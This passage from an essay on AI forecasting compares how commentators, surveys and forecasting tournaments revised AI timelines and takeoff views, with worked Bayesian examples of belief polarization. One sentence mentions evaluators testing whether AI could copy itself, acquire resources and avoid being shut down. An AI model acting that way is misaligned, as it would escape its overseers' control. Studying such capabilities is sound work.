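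Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months, and then make so much progress in one year that it would soon match the best experts in every field. AI's progress in mathematics impressed him most. He also cites OpenAI's report that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 worth a day in one summer.

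A researcher Patel knows believes that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, two years earlier, because many of the necessary ideas already existed. Patel argues that if human researchers often leave good combinations of ideas untried for years, AI that tries them tirelessly could make fast progress without unusual insight. A reader objected that much of the work lies in choosing what to measure and creating suitable data. Patel replied with a study he had helped fund, in which better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better designs did. Most of the data improvements came from filtering text and generating new examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

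He stands by his earlier argument and still says that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematics problem but cannot edit his videos. But he now expects automated research to remove such weaknesses quickly, whereas before he expected them to hold AI back for years. His forecast changed by several years, though this could look like absorption because he explains new events while keeping an old belief. His old forecasts haven't failed yet, because neither of his 2025 deadlines has passed.

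Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, moved less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo discuss whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's probability at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo's above 50, while Erdil puts his own at 10 to 20. Erdil thinks they disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding ways to use a fixed supply of chips much more efficiently, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate research in 2027 and that progress will then probably speed up a great deal.

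The gap is smaller than it sounds. An observation four times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's would move someone from 20 to 50 per cent, though someone starting at 10 per cent would need one nine times as likely. The question also has a deadline, so its outcome will be evidence too. Using 20 per cent for Erdil, the likelihood ratio will be at least 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour if the explosion happens in time, and at least 1.6 in Erdil's if it doesn't. Unlike the olympiad bet, this question is about takeoff itself, but a pause or slowdown would invalidate the comparison, since Kokotajlo's forecast assumes there won't be one.

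In February 2026 Cotra suggested that the dispute had moved to how fast AI would change the physical world. That description fits these two less well than it fits people who agree that AI will soon do most intellectual work but disagree about factories and robots, because these two disagree about what AI can do inside a data centre before it builds anything.

Yudkowsky has long been reluctant to name years. After GPT-4 he was more open to a long stage near human level. This was a change in his view of takeoff, but he gave no number, so nobody can say how large it was. He treated most other events before the threshold as compatible with his view, which counts as absorption by this test. The same goes for Sacks, Andreessen and the founders of e/acc, who gave no figures that later events could change.

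### Were the November updates late?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the November updates but complained that many people were only making updates they should have made earlier. He asked what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the company and OpenAI had already said about their own pace. A forecaster who can guess how a report will change their forecast should update before reading it. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worried that others were now overreacting.

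The August forecast helps to show how much the *AI 2027* authors had discounted what Anthropic's staff said. One of their methods starts with coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially until AI can replace human programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed at 20. Uplift minus one then has to go from 1 to 19, which takes:

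5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in an April survey. After an adjustment for the unusually strong Mythos model, their answers over time implied that uplift minus one doubles about every three and a half months. With those figures, it only has to grow from 3 to 19, and the wait for an uplift of 20 falls to about nine months.

So believing what the staff said would have moved the forecast for automated coding a year earlier. There was reason not to, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them. But Kokotajlo also chose a longer doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that uplift was growing more slowly. If forecasters defer to one another in this way, their forecasts can all be too late.

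Mowshowitz's complaint therefore has some merit, although METR's study did add new information. Outsiders had seen unpublished data and broadly supported Anthropic's account, which was a good reason to trust it more. Readers who had dismissed the company's figures as marketing had more to reconsider in November than those who already trusted Anthropic completely, who should have changed their views very little.

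### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys can show whether researchers across a field changed their views about takeoff or only about dates. AI Impacts surveyed 738 AI researchers in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and 2,778 in autumn 2023, after GPT-4. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents collectively gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2060 in the first survey and by 2047 in the second.

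Both surveys also included an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI does nearly all research and development. In each survey, a little over half of those asked gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right. Opinion on the explosion hardly changed while the forecast date moved by 13 years in little more than a year, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed researchers' timelines much more than their views of takeoff.

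The comparison is limited because respondents chose from five broad bands of probability, which could hide small changes, and the two surveys did not follow the same people. Answers about dates also depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast in the 2023 survey was 2116, although that had also moved earlier, from 2164.

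In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records on geopolitical questions, to study why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that after weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, and that neither group had moved far towards the other.

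The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. The groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which the worried put at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics could imagine AI doing great harm eventually, but expected the world to change too slowly for it to happen this century.

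In 2025 the institute scored the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups had underestimated AI, but forecasters' accuracy on such questions had no clear connection with how much long-term danger they expected. Being wrong about the olympiad gave the sceptics a reason to revise their forecasts of AI's abilities, but they could not infer from it what those abilities would lead to.

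A year later, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated progress. In March 2025 he had published estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and progress was faster than they implied.

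These errors are mainly about how soon AI would reach a given level, and people with either view of takeoff could have made them. But in Todd's comparison, the forecasters with the best general records were among the least accurate about AI over those 18 months, which weakens any argument that takeoff must be gradual because sober forecasters expect slow progress.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

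If two people agree on how likely an observation is under each view, seeing it should move their forecasts in the same direction. If their forecasts move in opposite directions, they may disagree about those likelihoods, and neither is necessarily being unreasonable.

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, the psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) used probability networks to show that people who follow the rules of probability can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. This can happen when the meaning of the evidence depends on another question they already disagree about.

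The gap between AI's test scores and its revenue is a good example, since commenters had claimed it for both sides. If the scores are accurate, the gap suggests that AI's abilities are running ahead of its effects on the economy, as the sudden view expects. If the scores are inflated, it suggests that useful ability is growing slowly, which fits a gradual takeoff better. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on these invented probabilities of seeing such a gap:

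| | If takeoff will be sudden | If takeoff will be gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores are accurate | 60% | 20% |
| Test scores are inflated | 20% | 60% |

Anna and Ben both start with a 50 per cent chance of sudden takeoff. Anna is 80 per cent sure that the scores are accurate, while Ben is 80 per cent sure that they are inflated. For Anna, the chance of seeing the gap is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 if takeoff will be sudden, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 if it will be gradual. After seeing the gap, she should raise her chance of sudden takeoff to 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.28), or 65 per cent. Ben's two figures are reversed, so he should lower his to 35 per cent. A second, independent observation of the same kind would move Anna to 74 per cent and Ben to 26 per cent.

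Neither has made a mistake, and more evidence of this sort will push them further apart. But if, after seeing the first gap, they learn for certain that the scores are accurate, both should move to 75 per cent. Tests of AI on real work inside companies, like the ones Naam used, can therefore do more to resolve their disagreement than another benchmark record.

People can also abuse this defence, because they can justify almost any reading of an event by choosing a background assumption afterwards. Anna and Ben are reasonable because they held their views about test scores before they saw the gap. Erdil and Kokotajlo have likewise said in advance that what divides them is how far AI can improve its own software without more chips.
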